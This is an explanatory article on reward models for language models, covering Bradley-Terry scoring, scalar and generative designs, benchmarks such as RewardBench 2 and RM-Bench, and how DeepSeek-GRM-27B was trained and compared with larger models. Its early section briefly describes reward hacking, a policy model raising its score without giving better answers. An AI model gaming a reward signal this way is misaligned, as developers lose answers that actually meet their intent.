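# Evaluating open-weight generalist reward models against larger models

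## What reward models do and what it means for a small one to match a large one

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's answers. It takes a prompt and one or more responses, and it outputs a score for each response or a preference for one of them. Developers use these outputs in place of human ratings, either to train the language model or to pick its best answer. Most reward models are themselves language models adapted to judge responses. Their size is measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and it varies widely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives an example with 350 million parameters, and the chip maker Nvidia has built one with 340 billion.

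Larger reward models cost more to run, but they tend to judge better, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *REWARDBENCH 2* when they trained their own at two sizes. A reward model has to score every answer a language model tries during training, so a small one that judged as well as a large one would save a good deal of money. Several groups say they have built one. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported that their DeepSeek-GRM-27B, with 27 billion parameters, performed comparably to a model with 671 billion. The meaning of such a result depends on how each model produces its scores and, above all, on which larger model the small one is compared with.

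### Why developers train language models with reward models

A language model is first trained to predict the next word of text from the internet. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that this goal differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Reinforcement learning can bring the model closer to the second goal by letting it try things out and using a reward signal to strengthen what worked. But for most of what people ask of a language model, nobody can write a formula for the reward.

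*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed the same problem in video games and simulated robotics. For example, it is not clear how to define scrambling an egg well in terms of a robot's sensor readings. If the definition is too simple, the robot can score well without doing what the person wanted. Having a person rate everything is also impractical, since the learner may need thousands of hours of experience. The team therefore trained a second model to predict human choices. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to pick the better one. The second model learned from these choices, and the learner trained on its predictions. The learner needed human feedback on less than 1% of its interactions. The team asked for comparisons rather than scores because people found comparisons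 easier to give in some domains.

Ouyang and colleagues applied this method to OpenAI's GPT-3 in three steps. First, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on good answers written by forty contractors. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict their preferences. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model, called the policy model in this role, to earn higher rewards on about 31,000 prompts. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The contractors preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues stress that the preferences were those of the contractors and the researchers, not human values at large.

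In symbols, the policy model $\pi$ is to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term is a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting away from the model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with which training began. The reward model here does the job that the environment does in ordinary reinforcement learning, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF. In a game of chess the rules settle who has won. In RLHF the only verdict on an answer comes from a model that somebody trained.

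Training pushes the policy model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. The policy model can then raise its score without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. An inaccurate reward model is therefore a problem for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

The other main use needs no training of the policy model at all. In best-of-N selection the language model writes $N$ responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them as $r_1, \ldots, r_N$, and the user sees only the response with the highest score:

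$$S(R) = \arg\max_{j \in [1,N]} r_j$$

Malik and colleagues tested best-of-N selection by drawing 16 responses per prompt from a language model with 8 billion parameters and using each of 113 reward models to pick one. A mistake in best-of-N selection spoils one answer, whereas a recurring mistake in RLHF gets trained into the policy model's parameters. Rejection sampling, in which a developer keeps the best-scoring responses and fine-tunes the language model on them, falls between the two.

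### The Bradley-Terry model

Human comparisons say which of two responses is better, and RLHF needs a number for each. The usual bridge is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Neural networks output numbers of either sign, so one writes the strength as $e^{r}$, with $r$ the reward. For two responses to a prompt $x$ this gives

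$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have rewards of 2.0 and 1.0, their strengths are $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$. Since $7.39/(7.39+2.72) \approx 0.73$, the model predicts a 73% chance that the judge prefers the first response. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the odds of a win.

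Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded human choices most probable. For a pair in which the judge chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 if the judge in the example preferred the first response and 1.31 if the judge preferred the second. In the second case, training pushes the two rewards towards each other and eventually past each other. Each push is proportional to $1-\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's. In the example, this factor is 0.27 when the model ranks the pair correctly and 0.73 when it doesn't. A pair that the model already separates correctly by a wide margin has almost no effect on training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

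The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so rewards of 102.0 and 101.0 also give 73%, and the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. A raw score of 8 from one reward model therefore cannot be compared with a 6 from another. Malik and colleagues converted scores to ranks before comparing them across reward models. For the same reason, a test of whether a small model matches a large one usually has to compare which responses each ranks first.

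The formula also simplifies how judges choose, by assuming that one score per response can account for every choice and that judges almost never err when two scores are far apart. Christiano and colleagues doubted the second assumption for their contractors, so they built in a 10% chance that a person had answered at random.

### Scalar, semi-scalar and generative models

A scalar reward model outputs only a number. To build one, a developer takes a pretrained language model and replaces the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that turns the model's final internal state into a single value. Scoring a response takes one pass through the network, so scalar models take little compute to run. However, *CAMEL* (2026) notes that the score comes without an explanation.

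A generative reward model writes its judgement as text, called a critique, and a simple program extracts the score or choice from it. An LLM judge works the same way, but it is a general-purpose language model simply prompted to compare or score responses. Semi-scalar models write a critique and also output a number. CLoud, for example, writes a critique, then uses a scalar layer to compute a score from it.

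Papers use these names differently. *RRC* (2026) recognises only two types, discriminative (that is, scalar) and generative. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also counts a model as generative if its score is the probability it assigns to a particular word, such as the label of the better response. Liu and colleagues class that design as semi-scalar. Readers comparing "generative" results from two papers should check which designs each paper includes under that label.

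*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, treats the way a reward model scores responses as a separate matter. Pointwise scoring gives each response its own score, so it works for any number of responses. Pairwise scoring picks the better of two, so it can't be used on a single response, and it takes a lot of work when there are many. Comparing 16 candidates with one another takes 120 comparisons. Bradley-Terry models learn from pairs, but they are pointwise because once trained they score each response alone. PairRM is a scalar model that is pairwise, since the sign of the one number it outputs shows which response is better.

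| Example | Kind | Scoring | Responses it accepts | What sampling again gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model | scalar | pointwise | one or more | the same number |
| PairRM | scalar | pairwise | two | the same number |
| CLoud | semi-scalar | pointwise | one or more | a new critique, nearly the same number |
| LLM judge asked for the better response | generative | pairwise | two, or more with a suitable prompt | a new critique, possibly a new choice |
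| DeepSeek-GRM | generative | pointwise | one or more | a new critique and new scores |

The last column matters a great deal for small models. A scalar model always gives the same score to the same prompt and response, so averaging repeated runs changes nothing. A generative model draws each word at random from a distribution, so a second run can weigh different considerations and produce different scores. Liu and colleagues exploit this by sampling $k$ judgements and adding up the scores for each response, a procedure called Voting@k. Suppose that three judgements rate two responses 7 and 7, then 8 and 6, then 7 and 8. The first judgement is a tie, but the totals are 22 and 21. These finer totals are useful because Malik and colleagues found that LLM judges rating on a scale of 1 to 10 often give several candidates the same score. With pairwise judgements one can only count votes, so a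 narrow preference counts as much as a wide one.

Semi-scalar models gain less from repeated sampling. When Liu and colleagues sampled CLoud eight times, its average over several benchmarks rose only from 68.5 to 68.8, because the score it gave a response hardly changed even when its critique changed a lot.

Each sample adds compute, because a generative model uses more compute the more text it writes. Liu and colleagues concede that generative models are far less efficient than scalar ones of equal size. Sampling in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total compute. A small generative model that judges each answer 32 times therefore takes up little memory but may still need a lot of compute.

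### Generalist models and narrower ones

Some answers can be checked without a reward model. A few lines of code can check whether an answer avoids the letter "u", and a program can compare a mathematics answer with a known solution. Such rule-based checkers give dependable rewards where a fixed criterion exists, though they can still make errors. Malik and colleagues found answers that differed from the reference only in rounding or units, and they verified every mathematics item in their benchmark by hand.

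Other reward models learn from data, but only for a single domain. In mathematics, for example, an outcome reward model trains on solutions labeled right or wrong, while a process reward model trains on labels for the individual steps.

A generalist reward model should judge responses in any domain, including essays and advice, where the criteria vary by prompt and no reference answer exists. Such a model can be better in some domains than in others. Malik and colleagues' best reward model built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 71.6 in mathematics, above the 69.9 of their best 70-billion-parameter reward model, but it averaged 73.3 across six domains, below the larger model's 76.1. A claim that a small generalist model matches a large one therefore has to hold across domains, and an average can hide a domain where it doesn't.

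### What "open" covers

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it. Outsiders can therefore repeat a benchmark, change the prompt or draw 32 judgements where the developer drew one. The training data may still be private. Liu and colleagues said they would open-source their models, but 1.07 million of their training examples came from in-house collections and part of their preference data was also internal, so outsiders can't search those examples for benchmark questions.

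Open data would allow that search, and open code would let others repeat the training, perhaps on a larger base model. Malik and colleagues published their benchmark's code and data under licences that permit reuse.

Access through an interface gives the user much less than any of these. A company such as OpenAI runs the model on its own computers, and the user sends prompts and receives text. The user cannot inspect the parameters. The company can also withdraw a version at any time, and then nobody outside the company can repeat a comparison with that version.

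### Three claims behind "matches a larger model"

The same-method claim is that a small reward model judges as well as one that the same team trained in the same way from a larger base model. If the training method stays fixed, the comparison isolates the effect of size, or shows how far extra sampling can make up for a smaller size. The comparison between 27 and 671 billion parameters is of this type. On one benchmark, 32 votes from the small model did about as well as a single judgement from the large one. Each such comparison needs to be checked for differences in training, and here the larger models went through only part of the training.

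The dedicated-model claim compares the small model with a larger reward model from another developer, such as Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. The two will differ in base model, training data and age as well as size. A win for the small model can help someone decide which to download, but it does not show that size no longer matters.

The LLM-judge claim compares a small reward model with a large general-purpose model prompted to act as a judge, such as GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, so calling it larger is an assumption, though a safe one. The result also depends on the prompt. Malik and colleagues asked each LLM judge both to pick the best of four responses and to rate each response separately, and reported whichever method worked better.

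A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the averages of Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-GRM-27B scored 69.9 with a single judgement, behind both the dedicated reward model Nemotron-4-340B-Reward (70.5) and GPT-4o as an LLM judge (71.3). With 32 votes it scored 71.0, which beat Nemotron but not GPT-4o. It beat both, with 72.8, only after a meta reward model, a second model trained to rate the judgements, removed the lower-rated half.

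Malik and colleagues report a different pattern of scores. Their own 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 72.8 and its 70-billion counterpart 76.1, so the same-method claim fails. But QRM-Gemma-2-27B, at 76.7, was level with two models that scored 76.5: INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a dedicated reward model more than twice its size, and Claude Opus 4, used as an LLM judge. GPT-4o scored only 64.9 on the same test, so a claim to have beaten an LLM judge means little unless the reader knows which judge and which version.

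## Choosing benchmarks and reading their scores

A benchmark for reward models is a fixed set of prompts and responses in which the better response to each prompt is already labeled. The reward model scores the responses, and its accuracy is how often it scores the better response higher. The test is quick to run. Malik and colleagues needed about 8 minutes to test a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters on their own benchmark, and 30 minutes for one with 70 billion. Interpreting the score is harder, because 70% can be strong on one benchmark and weak on another.

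Developers used to test reward models on data left over from earlier training runs. Annotators disagreed so often about those comparisons that accuracy could not rise above 60 to 70% (Lambert, Pyatkin et al., 2024). That paper, *RewardBench*, introduced the first benchmark made for testing reward models. Four more followed in October 2024. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) tests whether a response's style sways a reward model. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang et al., 2024) uses questions too hard for ordinary annotators to mark the answers reliably. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2024) covers 49 kinds of everyday and harmful requests. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has one part for human preference and one for correctness. *RewardBench 2* (Malik et al.) came in 2025.

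| Benchmark | Source of prompts | Source of responses | What settles the right answer | Items | Metric | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | existing test sets | many models, some people | existing labels, checked by hand | 2,985 pairs | accuracy | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | about 70% unseen requests from real users | 20 models, some people | code, people or LLM judges, depending on the domain | 1,865 prompts | picking one of four; a separate rule for Ties | 25% |
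| RM-Bench | existing test sets | nearly all GPT-4o | human checks, unit tests, answer keys | 1,327 prompts | accuracy over nine comparisons per prompt | 50% |
| JudgeBench | exams, puzzles, contests | GPT-4o | answer keys and unit tests | 350 pairs | accuracy over both orders | 50%, or 25% for some judges |
| RMB | real users | 14 models | GPT-4 ratings | 17,131 pairs, 3,786 lists | accuracy on pairs and on lists | 50% on pairs, at most 33% on lists |
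| PPE, human preference | Chatbot Arena users | 20 models | the user's vote | 16,038 pairs | mainly accuracy | 50% |
| PPE, correctness | five existing benchmarks | 4 models | answer keys and unit tests | 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each | accuracy on pairs, best-of-N | 50% on pairs |

To compare scores with different baselines, one can ask how far a score $s$ has moved from the guessing rate $b$ towards a perfect result:

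$$\frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

A score of 70% covers 40% of that distance on a benchmark of pairs and 60% on RewardBench 2.

### How the benchmarks make their wrong answers

Lambert and colleagues divided RewardBench into four sections. In most of the 358 Chat pairs, a strong model wrote the better response and a weak model wrote the worse one. The 456 Chat Hard pairs include trick items in which the wrong response reads well but answers a slightly different prompt. The 740 Safety pairs cover dangerous requests and harmless ones that sound alarming. The 1,431 Reasoning pairs compare correct code and mathematics with faulty versions. The original overall score also includes the older preference sets, at half weight. ArmoRM, the top model in the 2024 paper, scores 89.0 with them and 90.8 without, so readers should check which version of the score a developer quotes.

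When a strong model writes a benchmark's good answers and a weak one writes the bad answers, a reward model can score well just by recognising the strong model's style. Liu, Yao and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o write both, except for the harmful answers, which came from an uncensored version of Llama. The errors in the bad answers are small. In one example, the correct response says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model with 8 billion parameters gave the correct response 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, but it gave 4.66 to a longer response with the same mistake.

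Every RM-Bench prompt has a correct and a wrong response in each of three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing each correct response with each wrong one gives nine comparisons, three of which are "hard" because the wrong response is longer or better formatted. The average accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (70.1%) was about the same as that of Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron (69.5%). But Liu, Yao and colleagues report that Skywork-Reward got only 46.6% of the hard comparisons right, which is worse than guessing. Anyone who quotes RM-Bench in support of a small model should therefore give the hard accuracy as well as the average.

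For JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues drew several GPT-4o responses to each question and kept the questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. They reasoned that a model that can't answer a question reliably will also struggle to judge which of its answers are right. This makes the benchmark especially hard for GPT-4o. When the team rebuilt it with responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that model's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. When a small reward model beats GPT-4o on JudgeBench, it does so on questions chosen because GPT-4o answered them inconsistently.

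JudgeBench shows an LLM judge each pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped, and gives no credit if its two verdicts disagree. Tan and colleagues give 50% as the score for random guessing, which is right for a scalar reward model because its scores don't depend on the order. An LLM judge that guessed each time would pick the correct response in both orders only 25% of the time. A score of 40% is therefore worse than chance for a scalar model, but may not be for an LLM judge.

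In RMB, a list consists of one winning response and at least two losers, and the reward model must rank the winner above every loser. A scalar model that scored responses at random would pass a third of the lists with two losers and a quarter of those with three. Zhou and colleagues had generative models compare the winner with each loser separately, so one that guessed would pass only a quarter and an eighth of these lists, respectively. This probably helps explain why generative models' scores fell more than scalar models' scores from pairs to lists.

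### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues wanted prompts that no other benchmark had used. They took 1,313 prompts, 70% of the benchmark, from unreleased conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots that users agreed to share. Four of the six domains use these prompts. They have since been released, so anyone can now train a model on them.

| Domain | Prompts | What sets the correct response apart | How the team settled it |
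|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | it has no factual errors | two LLM judges had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | it obeys an exact constraint, such as an emoji after every sentence | code, then a check by hand |
| Math | 183 | it reaches the right answer | majority vote among models, then a check by hand |
| Safety | 450 | it declines a request that a model should not fulfil | GPT-4o with written rubrics, then a check by hand |
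| Focus | 495 | it answers the question asked, not a similar one | by construction, with a check of the method only |
| Ties | 102 | several responses are correct | written by hand with help from AI |

In every domain except Ties, the reward model is given one correct response and three wrong ones, and it gets credit only if it scores the correct one highest. LLM judges that rate each response separately can also earn half a point if the correct response shares the top rating with one other, or a quarter point if all four get the same rating.

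Some of the wrong Factuality responses contain errors that language models made on their own, and others contain subtle mistakes that the team told models to insert. Reward models found the natural errors harder to spot. RM-Bench's chat section uses only inserted errors, so its scores may overstate how well reward models spot errors.

Each item in the Safety domain compares one response that declines with three that comply, so a reward model that scored refusals higher regardless of the request would do very well. RM-Bench partly addresses this problem, because 157 of its safety prompts are harmless requests for which refusing is the wrong answer.

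Ties checks how a reward model treats answers that are equally good. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and a reward model should not care much which one it gets. The score has two parts. One is accuracy: every correct answer must score higher than every wrong one. The other is a margin rule: the gap between correct and wrong answers must be larger than the gap between the best-scored and worst-scored correct answers. Here are invented scores from three reward models for five responses to that prompt:

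| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (correct) | 5.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| Green (correct) | 4.6 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Violet (correct) | 4.1 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Brown (wrong) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Monday (wrong) | −1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Lowest correct minus highest wrong | 2.1 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Highest correct minus lowest correct | 0.9 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Accuracy | pass | pass | fail |
| Margin rule | pass | fail | fail |

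Model B ranks all five responses correctly, but its scores would still be a poor training signal. A policy model trained on them gains 4.5 points by switching from "violet" to "red" and only 0.5 by switching from "brown" to "violet". It would learn to say "red" every time before it learned to avoid wrong answers. The rule compares two gaps from the same model, so the scale of the scores doesn't matter. Doubling all of Model A's scores would double both gaps and leave the result unchanged.

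The 25% baseline doesn't apply to Ties. With three correct and two wrong answers, a random ranking puts all the correct ones above the wrong ones one time in ten, and the chance shrinks as the number of answers grows.

The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, regardless of how many prompts each domain contains. One Ties prompt therefore affects the overall score almost five times as much as one Focus prompt. The programme of ICLR 2026, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, lists the same benchmark as *RewardEval*.

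### Correctness and human preference

RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and half of PPE mostly measure correctness. A high score on them is evidence that a reward model usually prefers a correct response to an incorrect one, but not that it can choose the better of two correct explanations or two poems.

The other half of PPE measures preference. Users of Chatbot Arena, a public website, type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The 16,038 votes come from 6,120 people writing in more than 121 languages, and a little over half the prompts are in English. A high score means that the reward model can predict what these users like, even when they like a wrong answer. Tan and colleagues argue that on difficult questions people may choose the response that sounds more plausible or is longer.

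RMB also measures preference, but its labels come from GPT-4 instead of users. GPT-4 listed up to five features that a good response to each prompt should have, then rated every response from 1 to 5. Zhou and colleagues checked 200 pairs with human annotators, who agreed with GPT-4 on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. If GPT-4 agrees with people on 75% of pairs, a reward model that agrees with GPT-4 on 90% could agree with people on anywhere from 65% to 85%. The best model in the original RMB results was GPT-4o, which may have benefited from being closely related to the model that supplied the labels.

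Changing a model's prompt can raise its score on human preference while lowering its score on correctness, so a developer who compares prompts only on preference may pick the one that is worse at finding right answers. Frick and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-70B as an LLM judge with two prompts. One scored 65.3% on human preference and 59% on correctness, while the other scored 64.3% and 63%.

The two kinds of benchmark also have different ceilings. A perfect reward model would score close to 100% on a mathematics benchmark with sound labels. No model could do that on human votes, because people given the same two responses often choose differently. Zhou and colleagues put typical agreement in preference data at 70 to 80%. In the PPE results, the best single LLM judge matched 67.7% of votes and the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, matched 66.6%. Athene-RM-8B, a smaller model from the same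 developer, matched 64.6%. The two-point gap between the Athene models matters more than it would on a scale of 100, because even the best judge scored less than 18 points above guessing.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. On a saturated benchmark, almost any decent small model matches a large one. RewardBench's Chat section was already saturated in 2024. ArmoRM, with 8 billion parameters, and Starling-RM-34B, with 34 billion, both scored 96.9 on it, but on the Chat Hard section ArmoRM scored 76.8 and Starling-RM-34B scored 57.2.

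Scores on the rest of RewardBench soon approached the maximum too. Starling-RM-34B topped the list in March 2024, according to the Allen Institute for AI's launch post, *RewardBench*. Its overall score in the paper was 81.4, and ArmoRM soon scored 89.0. By October, Tan and colleagues found that the best model reached 97% on the reasoning sets, and they suspected that developers had trained on the same data.

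Scores fell again on RewardBench 2, where Malik and colleagues found that leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on RewardBench. One of their own reward models fell from 89.3 to 69.5. Part of the drop comes from the format, which requires the correct response to outscore three wrong ones. If a reward model prefers the correct response to any given wrong one 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, the correct response will outscore all three only $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ of the time. The real loss should be smaller, because a correct response that is scored too low tends to lose to several wrong ones at once. The rest of the drop comes from harder material. Precise instruction following, which RewardBench lacked, is the lowest-scoring domain for every leading model.

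Some good reward models changed order between RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Of the 17 models that Malik and colleagues trained, one scored 88.3 on RewardBench against another's 83.7, but was slightly behind it on RewardBench 2, at 67.1 against 68.5. Scores on the two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.97 across all 17, which suggests that the order hardly changed overall, but three of the models were deliberately bad, including one that scored 21.9 on RewardBench, and such outliers push a correlation up. The two benchmarks agreed less on reward models from other developers, possibly because some developers had tuned their models to RewardBench.

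In the table that Malik and colleagues published for RewardBench 2, the leader is a small model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with 84.1. Behind it come LMUnit, an LLM judge with 72 billion parameters (82.1), and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5). Scores have risen since. Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, which collects reported results, gave these as the best around the middle of 2026:

| Benchmark | Best score listed |
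|---|---|
| RewardBench | 97.8 |
| RM-Bench | 96 |
| JudgeBench | 93.3 |
| RewardBench 2 | 92.1 |
| RMB | 89.3 |
| PPE, human preference | 79.8 |

These figures are a rough guide. Wizwand lists 57.5 as the best score for precise instruction following, for example, but Malik and colleagues report 66.3 for the Skywork model. Still, the figures suggest that RM-Bench and JudgeBench are now also close to saturation, up from top reward model scores of about 70% and 64% in 2024. PPE's human votes have the lowest top score, and disagreement among voters may keep it low. RewardBench 2 still has room for improvement in its hardest domain, though less in its average score.

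### Benchmarks for new uses

An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model ranks first in four of the six rows above, but tests on less familiar material suggest that size still matters for reward models.

In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested judges on research reports that AI agents wrote after searching the web. Most of the reports are between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The team collected reports from 19 families of agents and scored them with detailed rubrics, using Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini as graders. It then grouped reports that answered the same question, had fairly close scores and were within 10% of each other in length. Annotators who had doctorates or were studying for one removed the groups where they completely disagreed with the AI graders. This left 160 pairs, 138 groups of three and 33 groups of four. The judge being tested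 has to pick the best report in each group and, in the larger groups, also rank them all. Each pair counts twice in the overall average, once as a choice and once as a ranking. Random guessing would score about 36%.

| Model | RewardBench 2 | DeepResearch RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 76.1 | 63.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, as LLM judge | 77.7 | 78.9 |

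The small Skywork model leads by 6 to 8 points on RewardBench 2. On research reports, it is 17 points behind Gemini 2.5 Flash and slightly behind the 70-billion-parameter reward model that Malik and colleagues trained. Some of the labels came from the related Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may have raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score. This can't explain most of the gap, because two versions of Qwen3-235B scored 77.8 and Kimi K2 scored 77.0.

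Liu, Zhong and colleagues conclude that generative models judge reports better than scalar ones do. But their results can't separate the effect of writing out a judgement from the effect of size, because nearly all the generative models they tested were large general-purpose ones. The only small one with a known size, Prometheus-7b-v2.0, averaged 36.4, about what guessing would give. They didn't test a small generative reward model of more recent design.

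Scores also depend on how many candidates the model compares. GPT-4.1 scored highest on pairs, at 91.9%, but picked the best of three reports only 60.1% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 91.3% of the time. A developer who plans to use a reward model for best-of-N selection should therefore test it on larger groups as well as pairs.

Other benchmarks extend the idea to other media. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) covers responses that mix text and images. A reward model that reads only text can't be evaluated on it, so calling that model "generalist" can only mean that it is generalist about text.

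### Which benchmarks support the word "generalist"

A second benchmark doesn't always add much evidence. RM-Bench and RewardBench share several sources of prompts, including AlpacaEval for chat, HumanEvalPack for code and XSTest for safety. Across the 17 models that Malik and colleagues trained, scores on the two had a correlation of 0.98, so good scores on both are closer to one result than to two.

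Testing whether a reward model is a generalist requires several kinds of benchmark, and RewardBench on its own is no longer enough. RewardBench 2 is the best starting point, since it covers the widest range of correctness and most of its prompts were new. PPE's human votes add a test of preference and are the only part of the six benchmarks with a broad range of languages. RM-Bench's hard accuracy shows whether length and formatting bias a reward model's judgments. JudgeBench adds difficult reasoning. RMB is worth including for everyday tasks that the others barely cover, such as translation, summarising and role-playing, as long as the reader remembers that GPT-4 supplied the labels. A reward model meant for a more specialised task, such as judging research reports, also needs a test on that task.

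An evaluation should then report results by domain, since an average can hide a weak one. With six equally weighted domains, a 30-point deficit in one lowers the average by only 5 points, and a 6-point lead in each of the others cancels it. The RewardBench 2 results show something similar. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as an LLM judge, averages 75.4, and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 averages 75.3. On precise instruction following, Claude scores 54.4 and the Skywork model scores 37.5, which is only a sixth of the way from guessing to a perfect score. The Skywork model makes up the difference mainly on Ties and Safety.

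A reward model's weakness in one category matters most in training, where the policy model can exploit it. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted training results better than its average score did.

The gap in each domain is the useful figure when comparing reward models of different sizes. Malik and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model that scores about 3 points below its 70-billion-parameter counterpart on average. The smaller model is ahead on Focus (by 4.2 points), precise instruction following (2.5) and Safety (1.2), but behind on Factuality (by 7.0 points), Math (8.2) and Ties (11.9). A developer who claimed that it matches the larger model as a generalist would have to explain those three deficits.

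## How DeepSeek-GRM works and what its comparison with larger models measured

DeepSeek-GRM-27B is a generative reward model developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek and researchers at Tsinghua University. Liu and colleagues built it from Gemma-2-27B, an open-weight language model from Google, using their own training method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning (SPCT), which teaches the model to work out what a good response to each prompt would look like before it scores any responses. They compared it with other reward models of the same size, with larger models from other developers, and with two larger models of their own. The claim about 671 billion parameters comes from the last comparison, which is the hardest to interpret because the models differed in size, training, and number of judgements.

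### How the model arrives at a score

DeepSeek-GRM reads the prompt and all the responses together and writes a single text. It first states its principles, which are the criteria it will apply and the weight of each, and then writes a critique comparing the responses on those criteria. The text ends with a list of whole-number scores from 1 to 10, one per response, which a short program extracts.

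Suppose the model has to score two explanations of the tides for a six-year-old. It might use simple language and completeness as its principles, with most of the weight on simple language. It might then write that one explanation depends on the word "gravitational", and give that one a 5 and the other an 8. A proof in number theory would require quite different principles.

In symbols, for a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1, \ldots, y_n$, the model samples principles $p$, then a critique $c$ that depends on them, and a fixed rule $f$ extracts the scores:

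$$p \sim P_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_n), \qquad c \sim P_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_n, p), \qquad (S_1, \ldots, S_n) = f(c)$$

The same parameters $\theta$ produce both the principles and the critique. The model takes all the responses as input before it scores any, so a response's score can depend on the others in the list. A 7 in a list of two may not be equivalent to a 7 in a list of sixteen. A Bradley-Terry model doesn't have this problem because it scores each response alone.

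The developer still supplies some of the scoring criteria. DeepSeek's model card for a smaller, 16-billion-parameter version includes a prompt with four general criteria: following instructions, usefulness, level of detail and relevance. Each criterion has score bands. For example, a response that gives one example when the user asked for three should get 6 to 8 for following instructions. The model adds criteria specific to the request. According to the card, these tend to be brief and fairly fixed for simple requests with two responses, and more detailed for complex requests or for four or more responses.

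Responses with ample detail score highest on the level-of-detail criterion, which could favour long responses. RM-Bench would be a good test of this, but Liu and colleagues did not use it. *ReasonGRM* (2025) compares reward models on RM-Bench but leaves the row for DeepSeek-GRM-27B blank.

Liu and colleagues trained the model to write principles, instead of just asking for them, because an early experiment showed that good principles helped but that language models without this training didn't reliably produce them. Those models gained little from their own principles, but they judged better when the team kept only principles that had led to correct verdicts.

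### How DeepSeek trained the model

The first stage, rejective fine-tuning, teaches the model to write judgements in the right format. The team took prompts whose best response was already labeled and had DeepSeek-V2.5, a language model with 236 billion parameters, judge the responses to each prompt several times. They discarded every judgement whose scores contradicted the label. They also discarded prompts that DeepSeek-V2.5 got right every time, because these were too easy.

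That procedure loses the hardest items, which DeepSeek-V2.5 may never get right, so the team sampled some judgements with a hint in the prompt that identified the best response. Some of the resulting critiques went straight to the answer without a proper analysis of the responses, especially on reasoning tasks.

This left 186,000 sampled judgements. The team fine-tuned Gemma-2-27B on a mixture of these and 1,070,000 items of general instruction data (ordinary requests with answers), so it learned to judge partly from the output of a model almost nine times its size.

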